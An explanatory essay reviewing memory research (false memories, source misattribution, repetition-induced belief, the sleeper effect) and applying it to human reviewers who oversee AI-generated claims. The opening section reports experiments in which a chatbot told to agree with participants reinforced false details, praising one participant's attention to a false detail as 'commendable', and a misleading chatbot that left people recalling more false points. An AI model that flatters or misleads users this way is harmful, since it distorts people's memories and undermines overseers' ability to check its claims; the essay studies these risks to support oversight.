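An AI can also suggest a detail that a person later remembers having seen. In the robbery experiment from *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, three of the four groups answered 25 questions about the video, five of which contained false details. One group filled in a written survey, another answered a chatbot that followed a script, and a third talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce what they said. The fourth group was a control and skipped this stage.

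The table gives the average share of the five false details that participants remembered as real:

| Group | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Responsive chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot was not reliably worse than the survey, but the responsive one was worse than both, so its agreement and elaboration seem to have done more harm than the chat format. For example, it told one participant that their attention to a false detail was "commendable". A reviewer who discusses a finding with an agreeable AI might face a similar risk if the AI confirms her mistakes.

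A week later, the responsive chatbot's group had 1.8 times as many false memories as the control group, down from three times as many at first, because the control group's errors had almost doubled. The first memory test may have contributed to that increase, since its questions had to mention the false details. Participants who had talked to the responsive chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was in its own. Straight after the conversation, though, they had been less than half as confident in their false memories as in their accurate ones.

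The later experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4o, and articles on topics such as drug development and shoplifting. Hedrih reports that people who had talked to its misleading chatbot recalled the fewest true points and the most false ones. Their confidence was low, whereas the agreeable chatbot in the robbery experiment had made people more confident in their errors. An overseer therefore cannot rely on feeling uneasy to notice that an AI has altered her memory of a document.

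False details can also come from images. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which people looked at photographs and later saw altered versions of them. Those who saw AI-generated videos based on AI-edited photographs had about twice as many false recollections as the control group.

Some of the participants in these experiments may simply have trusted the AI. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people viewed household scenes and then chose between two answers about what the scenes contained. Before some of the questions, they saw an answer from a supposed AI or human partner, and half of these answers were wrong. People followed the AI about as much as the human, and followed both more closely if they had seen the scene for only 30 seconds. They knew where each answer came from, so they could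 follow it without being confused about its source.

### Editing and summarising an AI's findings

Suppose an AI tells an auditor that a program leaks passwords, and she writes up the finding in her own words without testing it. A week later, a colleague asks where the finding came from. This resembles the condition in which participants wrote up an AI's ideas, so she may well say she found the leak herself. Her colleague would then treat an untested AI claim as a human expert's conclusion. If the auditor also believes she found the leak, she has less reason to test the claim.

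Her summary could make the mistake more likely because it removes the AI's wording, which might have reminded her of the source. If she returns only to her own notes, she will see a sentence of her own with no sign of where the idea came from, as Zindulka and colleagues' participants did in the test. Those participants had no access to their chat history, but an auditor may be able to check hers.

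The risk probably depends on what the overseer does with the AI's output. Students in Perfect and Stark's experiments plagiarised more of the ideas they had improved, but not reliably more of those they had only rated for effectiveness. Someone who scores an AI's answers is therefore probably less likely to mistake them for their own than someone who edits them. This would be awkward for oversight, because the overseers who engage most closely with a finding could be the most likely to forget whose it was. Both experiments were small, though, and neither involved an AI.

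There are also good reasons to expect fewer errors from overseers than from the people in these experiments. Zindulka and colleagues' participants had to come up with ideas, and half of the ideas were their own, whereas a reviewer expects the material in her queue to come from an AI. Hollins and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who had contributed a smaller share of a group's ideas claimed fewer of the others' ideas and credited more of their own to others. If the same holds for reviewers, someone who adds an occasional correction to an AI's work should seldom misremember the rest as their own.

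Participants were also proposing solutions, not reporting facts. A person can wrongly believe she thought of using refillable bottles without becoming more certain that they would work. But an overseer who believes she established a claim herself, such as one about a password leak or a maximum dose, may think she has already checked it. None of these experiments measured whether people who claimed an AI's idea as their own then trusted it more.

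Participants also made the opposite error. When the AI had written up a participant's own idea, the participant credited the AI with it 36% of the time. An auditor who notices a fault herself and asks an AI to polish the description might later dismiss it as the AI's suggestion, even though a human had made the check.

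## When people forget the source, whom do they credit?

When people forget where a claim came from, they can guess based on who would be likely to say it (the plausibility rule) or who supplied most of what they have been reading (the frequency rule).

In the dose example, the plausibility rule favours a clinical guideline, because guidelines often state maximum daily doses. The frequency rule favours the AI, because an AI wrote nearly everything in the reviewer's queue. Whether she credits a trusted source, which is the third link, may therefore depend on which rule she follows, and experiments have found people using both.

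### Crediting whoever would plausibly say it

*Source memory for advertisements* tested the plausibility rule with 122 students, who read 80 statements about invented brands. Half sounded credible, such as "Glucose tablets from Delklate performed very well in a standardized comparative test", and half sounded non-credible, such as "Only the cornflakes from the brand Auve make breakfast irresistible". A label attributed each statement either to advertising or to an independent foundation for product testing. Credible and non-credible statements carried each label equally often, so a statement's credibility gave no clue to its source.

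About ten minutes later, the students took a surprise test. When they had forgotten a label, they guessed "advertising" more often for the non-credible statements than for the credible ones. The same happened in a second experiment with 111 people. Participants used credibility to guess the source even though they had just read dozens of statements in which the two were unrelated. Some may have been going by the type of content, since a testing foundation would report the results of a comparative test. Similarly, a dose sounds like something from a guideline.

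If overseers guess like this, they will tend to attribute an AI's obvious errors to the AI and its convincing errors to a more reliable source. They are also least likely to have caught the convincing errors the first time. However, most claims that sound right probably are right, so many misattributions of such claims would not make overseers less accurate.

People may also judge the source by how strongly they believe the claim. A book passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What makes fake news feel true when it isn’t?* (2020) describes an experiment by Fragale and Heath (2004) in which participants heard claims either two or five times, such as that the wax lining of Cup-o-Noodles cups causes cancer in rats. Participants then learned that some of the claims came from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid with low credibility, and others from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine known for testing products,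 and had to assign each claim to one of the two. They were more likely to choose *Consumer Reports* for claims they had heard five times. Repetition tends to make claims seem truer, and participants apparently inferred that claims that seemed true came from the more credible source.

Fragale and Heath's participants had no source to remember, because nobody had named the magazines while they were hearing the claims. The experiment shows how people guess a source, not how often they misremember one. An overseer is in a different position if she knows, each time a claim appears, that an AI wrote it. In the five experiments of Henkel and Mattson's *Reading is believing* (2011), undergraduates read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source. Repetition made statements from both sources seem more valid, but it also made the students more accurate about the source. An overseer who sees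 a claim five times in her queue has five chances to connect it with the AI. The greater danger is that she sees the claim again somewhere that doesn't name the AI, such as a colleague's summary.

The passage quoted by Nieman Lab also describes people remembering a real source but forgetting its message. The *Los Angeles Times* and the US Centers for Disease Control tried to debunk a rumour about "flesh-eating bananas". Some people came away believing the newspaper had warned them not to eat the bananas. A reviewer who reads a colleague's note rejecting the AI's dose could make the same mistake if she later remembers the colleague and the dose but not the rejection.

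### Believable statements and eyewitness claims

People also remember believable statements as having been backed by better evidence. Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, gave 183 people short scenes in which two speakers contradicted each other about the same event, such as a basketball game. Some speakers began with "I saw that", some with "Somebody told me that", and others just stated what had happened. Participants rated how much they believed each speaker, solved 50 sums, and then had to recall which kind of claim each speaker had made.

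The more participants had believed a statement, the more likely they were to recall it as an "I saw that" claim, even after the researchers allowed for what the speaker had actually said. Simple statements were the most vulnerable. Participants recalled 56% of them correctly, and when they were wrong, they chose "I saw that" 86% of the time on average. A further experiment with 159 people gave similar results.

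Although this error looks like a result of the plausibility rule, Mahr and Csibra think that people who hear someone describe an event assume at once that the speaker saw it, and later remember that assumption. If people had just leaned towards "I saw that" after forgetting the source, they should have made the same mistake with "Somebody told me" claims. But their errors on those claims were split about evenly between "I saw that" and no source.

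AI answers often state facts without saying how anyone established them. If Mahr and Csibra are right, a reader might assume on first reading that the AI had looked up a figure, such as a maximum dose, and later remember it as coming from a reference work. Better memory would not help then, because the reader would be accurately remembering their own assumption. This goes beyond what the experiments tested, because their statements were all about particular events that a speaker could have witnessed, unlike a maximum dose.

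### Claims people think they already knew

A reviewer who forgets that a claim came from an AI may think they already knew it. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (Felix Speckmann and Christian Unkelbach, 2024) reports four experiments with 773 participants. Participants read trivia statements, then saw them mixed with new ones and judged whether they had known each one before the study. In all four experiments, they claimed prior knowledge more often for the statements they had just read than for the new ones.

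*Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes a first experiment with 194 participants and 50 statements, 25 of which participants read in advance. One statement was that a koala's pouch opens towards the rear. In the second experiment, all the statements were false, such as "Golf was originally called mintonette", and participants said whether they had known they were false. Repetition increased these claims of knowledge too, but only slightly.

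The second experiment suggests that familiarity can make people feel they already knew a statement was true or false, depending on which the question implies. An overseer who had only read a claim before might therefore feel sure that she had already established whether it was true.

In the third and fourth experiments, participants who claimed to have known something also had to say how they knew it. They could choose a book, a newspaper or magazine, the radio, television, the internet, another person or "other". They could also answer that they did not remember how they knew, or that they had not known it after all. Very few chose the last option, so being asked for a source rarely made them withdraw the claim. This suggests that asking "where did you read that?" may not expose the error.

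Not all of these answers were mistakes. Some participants had read about koalas in a book, and seeing the statement in the study could have helped them remember that. But the researchers compared repeated statements with new ones, and participants should have been about equally likely to know either kind beforehand. Repetition therefore caused the extra claims of prior knowledge, though nobody can tell which individual answers were wrong.

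The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* reports that participants credited trustworthy sources even when they had originally considered the source untrustworthy. This is probably an overstatement, since Kara-Yakoubian mentions no untrustworthy source in any of the four experiments. The researchers do propose the effect as a hypothesis, though. The Debrief quotes them as saying that most statements people read online should enter semantic memory (memory for general facts) rather than episodic memory (memory for particular events). Sources are harder to retrieve from semantic memory, so "source substitution" might begin soon after a person first reads a statement.

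Books, television and the internet are plausible sources for trivia, but they are also where most people learned most of the trivia they know. Participants who named them may therefore have been following the frequency rule, based on a lifetime of learning rather than the last few minutes. Similarly, a reviewer trained in pharmacy may have learned hundreds of doses from guidelines and textbooks before she read her first AI answer, in which case guessing by frequency would also lead her to credit a guideline.

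### Crediting whoever supplied most of the material

Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2022), in *Coping with high advertising exposure*, kept the content the same and varied how much of it was labelled as advertising. In their first experiment, 93 people read 80 product statements that other readers had rated as neither credible nor incredible. One group saw 25% of the statements labelled "Advertising" and the rest labelled with the name of a trustworthy testing foundation. The other group saw the reverse proportions. After memorising digits for ten minutes, participants had to pick out the old statements from a mix of old and new ones and name the source of each.

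Under the probability-matching hypothesis, people who have forgotten a statement's source guess each possible source about as often as it occurred. If 75% of the statements they read came from advertising, they should guess "advertising" 75% of the time. The researchers used a multinomial processing tree model to distinguish these guesses from answers based on memory. The table shows how often participants guessed "advertising" when they recognised a statement but had forgotten its source.

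| Experiment | When 25% was advertising | When 75% was advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 93 people, who rated each statement's credibility | 49% | 78% |
| 73 people, who rated credibility and also saw some unlabelled statements | 49% | 76% |
| 89 people, who only read the statements | 46% | 67% |

In the second row, the percentages leave out the unlabelled statements and the guesses that a statement had no label.

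People who had seen more advertising guessed "advertising" much more often, as the frequency rule predicts. The effect was weaker but still present when people had only been asked to read the statements. But even when advertising had supplied only a quarter of the material, people guessed it nearly half of the time. Bell and colleagues call this a sceptical guessing bias, meaning that people guess the untrustworthy source more often than its frequency justifies.

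Another experiment, with 179 people, supports this explanation. Two research institutes supplied equal numbers of statements. When the researchers described one of them as a dubious company working for the advertising industry, participants guessed that it was the source 55% of the time. When the researchers described both as respectable, participants guessed the same institute 48% of the time.

This is encouraging for oversight, because it suggests that people who distrust a source may remain wary of claims whose origin they have forgotten. In the first experiment, participants wrongly credited the foundation with about 39% of the advertising statements they recognised when advertising was rare (a 0.77 chance of forgetting the source times a 0.51 chance of guessing "foundation"), and about 14% when it was common (0.64 × 0.22). Part of the improvement came from better memory, since participants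 remembered 23% of the sources when advertising was rare and 36% when it was common.

But participants also became more suspicious of the trustworthy source. They wrongly credited about 38% of the foundation's recognised statements to advertising when there was little advertising, and about 50% when there was a lot.

It is unclear whether people are as sceptical of AI as they are of advertising. In the trivia experiment by Metzger and colleagues, half of the statements came from AI sites, and participants who had forgotten the source guessed an AI site 51% of the time. Probability matching would produce this result without any extra suspicion of AI, but so would choosing at random.

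Participants may have used both rules in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment on writing with a chatbot. Half of the material came from the AI, and participants' guesses stayed fairly close to half, but they leaned towards crediting the AI for sentences and themselves for ideas.

### Which rule wins?

The advertising experiments also offer a check on Fragale and Heath's finding. If familiarity alone makes people think of a trustworthy source, they should credit that source more often with statements they recognise than with statements they don't recognise but guess they have seen. In Bell and colleagues' first experiment, this happened only when advertising was rare. In that case, participants guessed "advertising" for 49% of recognised statements and 62% of unrecognised ones. When advertising was common, they guessed it slightly more often for recognised statements (78% against 75%). The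 experiment with two research institutes and the one in which people only read the statements found no difference.

Where people think a familiar claim came from therefore seems to depend on what they have been reading. Participants who had just seen many advertisements had reason to think that a familiar product statement came from one of them. Fragale and Heath's participants didn't know how many claims came from each magazine, so they had little except how believable each claim seemed to help them judge its source.

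The best guess would use both frequency and plausibility. Suppose nine in ten of the dose claims a reviewer reads come from an AI and the rest from guidelines, so the odds favour the AI 9 to 1. Suppose also that a guideline claim is four times as likely as an AI claim to have this claim's wording and content. The odds fall to 9 to 4, so there is still a 69% chance that the claim came from the AI. If she considered only plausibility, she would put the chance that it came from a guideline at 80%.

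None of these experiments tested the two rules against each other. *Source memory for advertisements* varied plausibility while keeping the two sources equally frequent, and Bell and colleagues varied frequency while keeping plausibility the same. So we don't know whom people credit for a claim that sounds like a guideline when nearly everything they have read came from an AI.

### When work and outside reading mix

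The frequency rule should work well for some overseers. If a rater's queue contains only AI answers, she can infer that an AI wrote a claim just by remembering that she read it in the queue.

But this inference depends on source memory, because she has to remember where she read the claim. Participants in the advertising experiments had an easier task, because every statement they could recognise came from a single session that had ended minutes earlier. A reviewer reads guidelines, journals and news as well as AI answers, often on the same screen, and three weeks later she may not know which of these a figure came from. If she considers everything she has read about medicines, she may well have seen more guidelines and textbooks than AI answers, and the frequency rule will then give her the wrong source.

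Her job can make the two sources even harder to tell apart. To check AI answers, she has to look things up in guidelines, so she reads both about the same drugs on the same afternoon. Outside work, she will also read unlabeled AI-written text, so even if she remembers reading a claim at home, she can't conclude that a person wrote it.

A correct guess about the source may also fail to influence the reviewer's decision. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) had 527 people read 60 product statements, of which either 20% or 60% were advertisements. Participants then rated these statements as truer than 60 new ones, and the proportion of advertisements made no measurable difference. In the 2022 experiments, a similar change in proportions had strongly affected people's guesses about sources. People may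 therefore use their knowledge that most of what they read was advertising when asked for a source, but not when judging whether a statement is true. A reviewer might correctly answer "probably the AI" if a colleague asked where the dose came from, but approve it without considering the source if nobody asked.

### What happens to 1,000 AI claims

The estimates from the trivia experiment show how much depends on guessing. Suppose an overseer reads 1,000 AI-written claims and later has to call each one new or assign it to an AI or human-written site. Suppose also that her memory is like that of Metzger and colleagues' participants:

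1. She recognises 790 of the claims (*D* = 0.79).
2. She remembers the exact website for 1% of these, or about 8 (*c* = 0.01). She never remembers only that the site was an AI one (*d* = 0.00), so she has to guess the source of the other 782.
3. She does not recognise 210 claims, but guesses that 45% of them are old (*b* = 0.45). This adds about 95 guesses about the source, for a total of about 877.
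4. The participants guessed an AI site 51% of the time, so she guesses a human-written site for the other 49%. That is 383 of the 782 recognised claims and 46 of the 95 unrecognised ones, or about 430 in all after rounding.

If she knew that nearly everything she had read was AI-written, and so guessed a human-written site only 10% of the time, she would credit one with about 88 of the 877 claims (78 recognised and 9 unrecognised). She would make about a fifth as many of these errors without remembering any better.

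If she instead mistook the claims for outside reading and guessed an AI site only 10% of the time, she would credit about 789 of the 1,000 to human-written sites. The table also shows the errors she would make on 1,000 human-written claims, assuming that, like the participants, she remembers human-written sites slightly better.

| How often she guesses "AI" | AI claims credited to a human-written site, per 1,000 | Human-written claims credited to an AI site, per 1,000 |
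|---|---|---|
| 10% | 789 | 75 |
| 51% | 430 | 385 |
| 90% | 88 | 679 |

Guessing "AI" 90% of the time therefore helps most when an AI wrote most of the material. If 900 of 1,000 claims came from an AI, raising that rate from 51% to 90% would reduce the claims credited to the wrong kind of source from about 425 to about 147. If only 500 did, the reduction would be from about 407 to about 384. An overseer may still prefer to guess "AI", because if she wrongly suspects a guideline, she usually only loses the time it takes to look something up, whereas wrongly trusting a dose suggested by an AI could harm a patient.

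The figure of 90% is an assumption. In the advertising experiments, when 75% of what participants saw was advertising, they guessed "advertising" between 67% and 78% of the time, so a figure near 90% is plausible for a queue that is almost entirely AI-written. The calculation also assumes that her memory for sources stays the same. It could be better if she pays more attention to sources than people preparing for an imaginary pub quiz, or worse after three weeks.

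These figures all overstate how often people would misattribute claims unprompted, because the test had no "I don't know" option. When König and colleagues let readers answer in their own words, almost none named a trusted source. No experiment has measured what share of wrong guesses people would make unprompted. If the overseer would have made only one in ten of her 430 wrong guesses unprompted, she would credit 43 claims to human-written sites. The test also used websites like Wikipedia, which many people would trust less than a clinical guideline.

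But an overseer who does not name a source may still rely on the claim. Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants could say that they knew something but did not remember how. A reviewer who says this about the dose has not credited a guideline, but she may be no more likely to look the dose up than if she had.

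## Do doubted claims gain belief through repetition and forgetting?

People tend to judge repeated statements truer than new ones, which is known as the illusory truth effect. A reviewer who cannot say where a drug dose came from may therefore still find it convincing because she has seen it before. Reviewers should doubt an AI's unchecked answers, so for oversight it matters whether the effect also occurs with claims that people had reason to doubt at first.

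### The standard experiment

Participants first read a list of statements that most people would be unsure about, such as "The actor Keanu Reeves was born in Lebanon". They may also do a small task, such as rating how interesting each statement is. Later, they rate the truth of the same statements mixed with new ones. Researchers usually rotate the lists so that each statement is old for some participants and new for others. If the old statements get higher truth ratings on average, repetition must be the reason.

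Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies of this kind, with 31,184 participants, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They estimated the effect at *g* = 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Here *g* is the difference between the average ratings of old and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings and adjusted slightly for small samples.

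Suppose a reviewer accepts any claim that seems more likely true than false, and would accept half of the claims she has never seen. If her impressions follow a bell curve, raising them by 0.37 standard deviations would make her accept about 64%. This conversion is rough because some studies report how much single ratings vary, while others report how much average ratings vary between people.

The estimate already corrects for publication bias. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which suggests that small studies with weak results often went unpublished. So Ye and colleagues estimated what a study with almost no sampling error would find. Many papers left out statistics needed for the calculation, and the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they filled the gaps.

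The effect also varied widely between studies. It was 0.41 for ordinary statements but 0.17 for news headlines, and it was much weaker when people judged truth at first reading. Together, the design features that Ye and colleagues examined accounted for only about 37% of the variation between studies, so the average effect of 0.37 is not a reliable estimate for a new setting such as a review queue.

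Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably raised belief in extremely implausible statements. But PsyPost's *Repetition boosts belief in false climate claims even for climate science advocates* describes an experiment in which repetition made climate-sceptical claims seem truer even to people who supported climate science.

### Why repetition makes claims seem truer

The most common explanation for why repetition increases belief is processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to take in. A statement is easier to read the second time. People have learned that statements that are easy to read are often true, so they treat the ease as a sign of truth, even when it comes only from having read the statement before.

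Two kinds of experiment support this. *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) describes one in which participants judged statements true more often when better colour contrast made them easier to read. Ye and colleagues cite work in which people learned to associate ease with falsehood, and repetition then made statements seem less true. An overseer who often finds that easy-to-read answers are wrong might, in principle, learn the same association.

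The referential theory puts more weight on what people already know. Calio and colleagues illustrate it with the statement that Manfred von Richthofen, known as the "Red Baron", was a German fighter pilot in the First World War. Reading this activates a person's memory entries about the Red Baron and the war, and links them or creates new ones. The next time she reads it, more of these links are in place and they fit together better. According to the theory, she judges truth by how many matching entries she finds and how well they cohere. Better coherence also makes the statement easier to process, so the two explanations are compatible.

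On both accounts, repeating a claim should increase belief in it even if the wording changes. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 for reworded statements and 0.36 for statements repeated word for word. The difference was not statistically reliable, and only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from reworded statements, but rewording clearly did not remove the effect. *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) reports that the effect extends to statements people can infer from what they read earlier.

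This makes the effect more relevant to oversight, because an AI rarely repeats an answer word for word. In the dose example, the reviewer might first read that adults can take up to 80 milligrams a day, and later that two 40-milligram tablets daily are safe. The second claim follows from the first, so having read the first could make the second seem truer.

### How long the effect lasts

Delay made no consistent difference in the meta-analysis. The effect was 0.46 when the truth ratings followed immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. But these figures come mostly from different experiments, which used different statements and tasks.

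In the first session of *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), 567 British adults sorted trivia statements by topic. They then rated the truth of some of these statements, mixed with new ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. They did the same with other sorted statements a day, a week and a month later. Sorted statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones in the first session, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month.

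In the dose example, the two answers are three weeks apart, so the effect probably falls between the last two figures. If the reviewer would accept half of new claims, she would accept about 54% to 58% of claims she had read once three weeks earlier. The change is small for any one claim, but it could add up over thousands.

The effect of repetition shrank by about four fifths over the month. Henderson and colleagues point out that this contradicts one explanation of the effect, that repeated statements seem truer because people forget where they read them and imagine a better source. If that were the cause, the effect should have grown as people forgot more.

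However, the experiment provides little evidence about doubted claims. Nobody had given the participants a reason to distrust the statements, so forgetting the source could not remove a doubt. An overseer who knew that an AI wrote a claim does have a doubt, which forgetting the source could remove.

### How much each repetition adds

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) tested many more repetitions than usual. In a session of about an hour, participants read trivia statements and rated how interesting each one was every time it appeared. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and some new ones from 1 to 6.

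| Times read a week earlier | Average truth rating, first experiment (51 people) | Average truth rating, second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first reading added 0.62 points, the next eight together added 0.52, and the following 18 added 0.09, which was indistinguishable from zero. Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, meaning each repetition adds less than the one before.

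So most of the harm may come from the first time an overseer reads a claim. Cutting the number of times she sees it from 27 to 9 would probably make little difference. But the participants saw all the repetitions in one sitting, whereas an overseer might see a claim once a week for months. Hassan and Barber expect spaced repetitions to have a stronger effect, and mention preliminary results that support this.

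Repetition can also make readers suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which the claim that microcredit reduced poverty appeared up to seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The repetition increased belief in the claim, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, and this suspicion reduced belief. An AI that repeats a point insistently within one answer might provoke the same suspicion, while one that mentions it in passing in many answers might not.

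Overseers may not notice that repetition is affecting them. Mattavelli, Bena and colleagues (2023) report in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* that people underestimate this influence more for themselves than for others. An employer also couldn't easily select reviewers who resist it. Calio and colleagues measured the effect twice in 166 people, about a week apart, and a person's first score barely predicted the second. Some people may be less susceptible, but the usual measure is too noisy to identify them.

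### Claims from a source known to be wrong

Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci (1992) studied what happens when people have good reason to reject a claim. They told participants that some sources were truthful and others were not. Participants later judged the statements without being shown who had made them. The researchers argued that these judgments were influenced separately by recollection of the source, which takes deliberate effort, and by a feeling of familiarity, which arises automatically.

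A simple model shows how these combine. Suppose a participant has read a statement before:

1. With probability *R*, she recollects its source. She then calls the statement true if the source was truthful and false if it was not.
2. Otherwise she relies on familiarity, and calls the statement true with probability *F*. She has forgotten the source, so *F* is the same for both kinds.

She therefore accepts statements from truthful sources with probability *R* + (1 − *R*)*F*, and statements from untruthful sources with probability (1 − *R*)*F*. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives *R*, and dividing the second by 1 − *R* gives *F*, so researchers can estimate both influences from the answers alone.

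Suppose participants accept 71% of statements from truthful sources, 51% of those from known liars and 50% of new statements. Then *R* is 0.20 and *F* is 0.51 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.64. The participants do slightly better than if they ignored the source, but they still accept liars' statements slightly more often than new ones. At this value of *F*, that happens whenever participants recollect the source less than about 22% of the time.

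In practice, people seem to recollect more than that, at least under experimental conditions. Ye and colleagues found that when participants learned at first reading that a statement's source was false, they later rated the statement 0.73 standard deviations less true than new ones, the reverse of repetition's usual effect. In the model, participants would have to recollect the source nearly two thirds of the time to produce this result. Ye and colleagues advise caution because their estimate rests on only 16 effect sizes and an exploratory analysis. An overseer would also remember fewer sources after weeks of reading.

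Unlike a known liar, an AI may make mostly true claims, so remembering that it wrote a claim is a reason to check the claim, not to call it false. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people were more likely to believe false information from someone indifferent to the truth than from someone trying to deceive them. Repetition also made the indifferent speaker's statements seem much truer. This suggests that people find it harder to resist believing a source they consider careless than one they consider dishonest.

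The model can include this difference. Suppose the reviewer accepts 40% of the claims that she remembers came from an AI, 50% of new claims, and 64% of familiar claims whose source she has forgotten. If she remembers the source with probability *R*, she accepts the AI's claims with probability 0.40*R* + 0.64(1 − *R*). To keep this from exceeding the 50% rate for new claims, she must remember the source at least 58% of the time, compared with 22% for known liars. Mild distrust therefore protects her much less than certainty that the source is wrong.

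If the reviewer forgets every source, her acceptance of the AI's claims rises from 40% to 64%. Ten percentage points of that rise come from losing her reason for doubt, and the other 14 from familiarity. After three weeks, familiarity would add only about 4 to 8 points on Henderson and colleagues' figures, so losing the doubt would account for more than half of the rise. All of this depends on the assumed starting rate of 40%, which would be lower for a more sceptical reviewer.

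In *Reading is believing*, repetition increased belief in statements from both reliable and unreliable sources, which fits this account. The increase appeared at various delays, even when participants remembered little about the statements or who had made them. It didn't matter whether participants learned that a source was unreliable before or after reading, and they remembered unreliable sources no better than reliable ones.

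These results seem to conflict with the reversal that Ye and colleagues found, but the experiments differ in two ways. An unreliable source, unlike one that is always false, can still be right about a particular statement. Ye and colleagues also left out studies in which participants read a statement several times before judging it, which would make the statement more familiar.

Showing the overseer the source again when she judges the claim would remind her why she doubted it. But the claim would still be familiar, and people tend to rate a statement higher if they have read it before, even when they can see its source while judging it.

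### The sleeper effect

People believe repeated statements more than new ones, but a single message can also become more persuasive over time. In the sleeper effect, people are at first unmoved by a message because they distrust its source or have some other reason to discount it, and later move towards its conclusion. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces the idea to research on American soldiers during the Second World War, which found that an army propaganda film had influenced their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

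The first explanation was that people forget the source and remember the message. But in later experiments, many participants could still name the untrustworthy source at the follow-up, so Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss proposed in 1951 that people remember both the source and the message but no longer connect them. If so, a reviewer might correctly say that the AI recommended a treatment when asked, yet not think of the AI when she next considers that treatment.

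A third explanation is that the message and the reason to doubt it both lose influence, but at different rates. In 1988, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found support for this in 17 experiments. The sleeper effect mostly appeared when participants read the message before learning of a reason to doubt it. The researchers suggested that the information people receive first influences them for longer.

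Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 sets of results from 24 reports. On average, people who had received a reason to discount a message became more persuaded over time by only 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.15. These groups averaged only 27 people, far too few to detect such a small change, which helps explain why some earlier reviewers concluded that the effect did not exist.

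The effect was stronger when the message was convincing and the reason for discounting it was strong enough to suppress its influence at first. People also changed more if they were able and motivated to think about the message, and if they learned of the reason after the message.

A 1978 experiment by Charles Gruder and colleagues illustrates the second condition. Participants read a persuasive message followed by different reasons to reject it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how their initial agreement differed from that of people who had not read the message.

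| What followed the message | Persuasion straight afterwards | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| A note that its conclusion was false | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| A statement that provoked readers to resist it | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| A note that repeated the conclusion and called it wrong | 0.15 | +0.23 |
| The provoking statement and the note that repeated the conclusion | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| The provoking statement and a note that did not repeat it | 0.07 | +0.44 |

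The groups of readers that rejected the message almost completely at first later moved towards it the most, while those on whom the note had barely worked had little room to move further. But part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. Both columns use the immediate measurement, so if chance made a group's first answers too low, the group would appear both less persuaded at first and more changed later.

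Some overseers fit the conditions for the sleeper effect well. Suppose an auditor reads an AI's careful argument that a program is secure, finds it convincing, and then learns that the same AI has failed a test on similar programs. She thought hard about the argument and learned the reason to reject it only afterward. A few weeks later, she may remember the argument better than the failed test.

The sleeper effect is less likely for a rater who knows before she starts that everything in her queue comes from an AI, because the effect did not appear in most experiments where the reason for doubt came first. A moderator who finds an AI label at the end of a text is closer to the auditor's situation. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to warnings on fake news, and points out that a reader may see an article again without its warning, for instance when a friend sends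 it.

Over time, a doubted claim becomes less familiar, as it did over the month Henderson and colleagues studied, and so less believable. But the doubt may fade too, which would make the claim more believable. The average sleeper effect is small enough that overseers will seldom come to believe a claim just because time has passed. The risk is greater if they reread the claim after the doubt has faded, because rereading makes it familiar again without necessarily renewing the doubt.

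### When repetition makes the source more credible

An overseer may remember a claim after forgetting their distrust of its source. Repetition may also weaken the distrust itself. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility*, by Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach, reports four experiments that tested this. In the first, 90 participants read 40 statements, each from a different person. Half of the statements were repeated. Participants judged the repeated statements truer than the others, and the people who made them more credible.

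In the second experiment, 65 participants rated the truth of repeated and unrepeated statements from different people, and then judged new statements from the same people. When judging the new statements, they gave more credit to the people whose earlier statements had been repeated.

The third experiment, with 180 participants, did not find the effect when participants had not first rated the statements for truth. This suggested that people might need to judge claims before giving their sources extra credit. But the fourth and largest experiment, with 435 participants, found the effect regardless of what participants did while reading. The effect seems real, but the mixed results leave its size and limits uncertain.

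If the same happens with AI, an overseer could come to rely on it too much without misremembering a source. For example, an AI might tell a reviewer many things she has already read elsewhere. These claims would feel true, so the AI would seem reliable, and she would then give its unfamiliar claims more credit. If she already remembered that every claim came from the AI, a record of each claim's source would not correct her.

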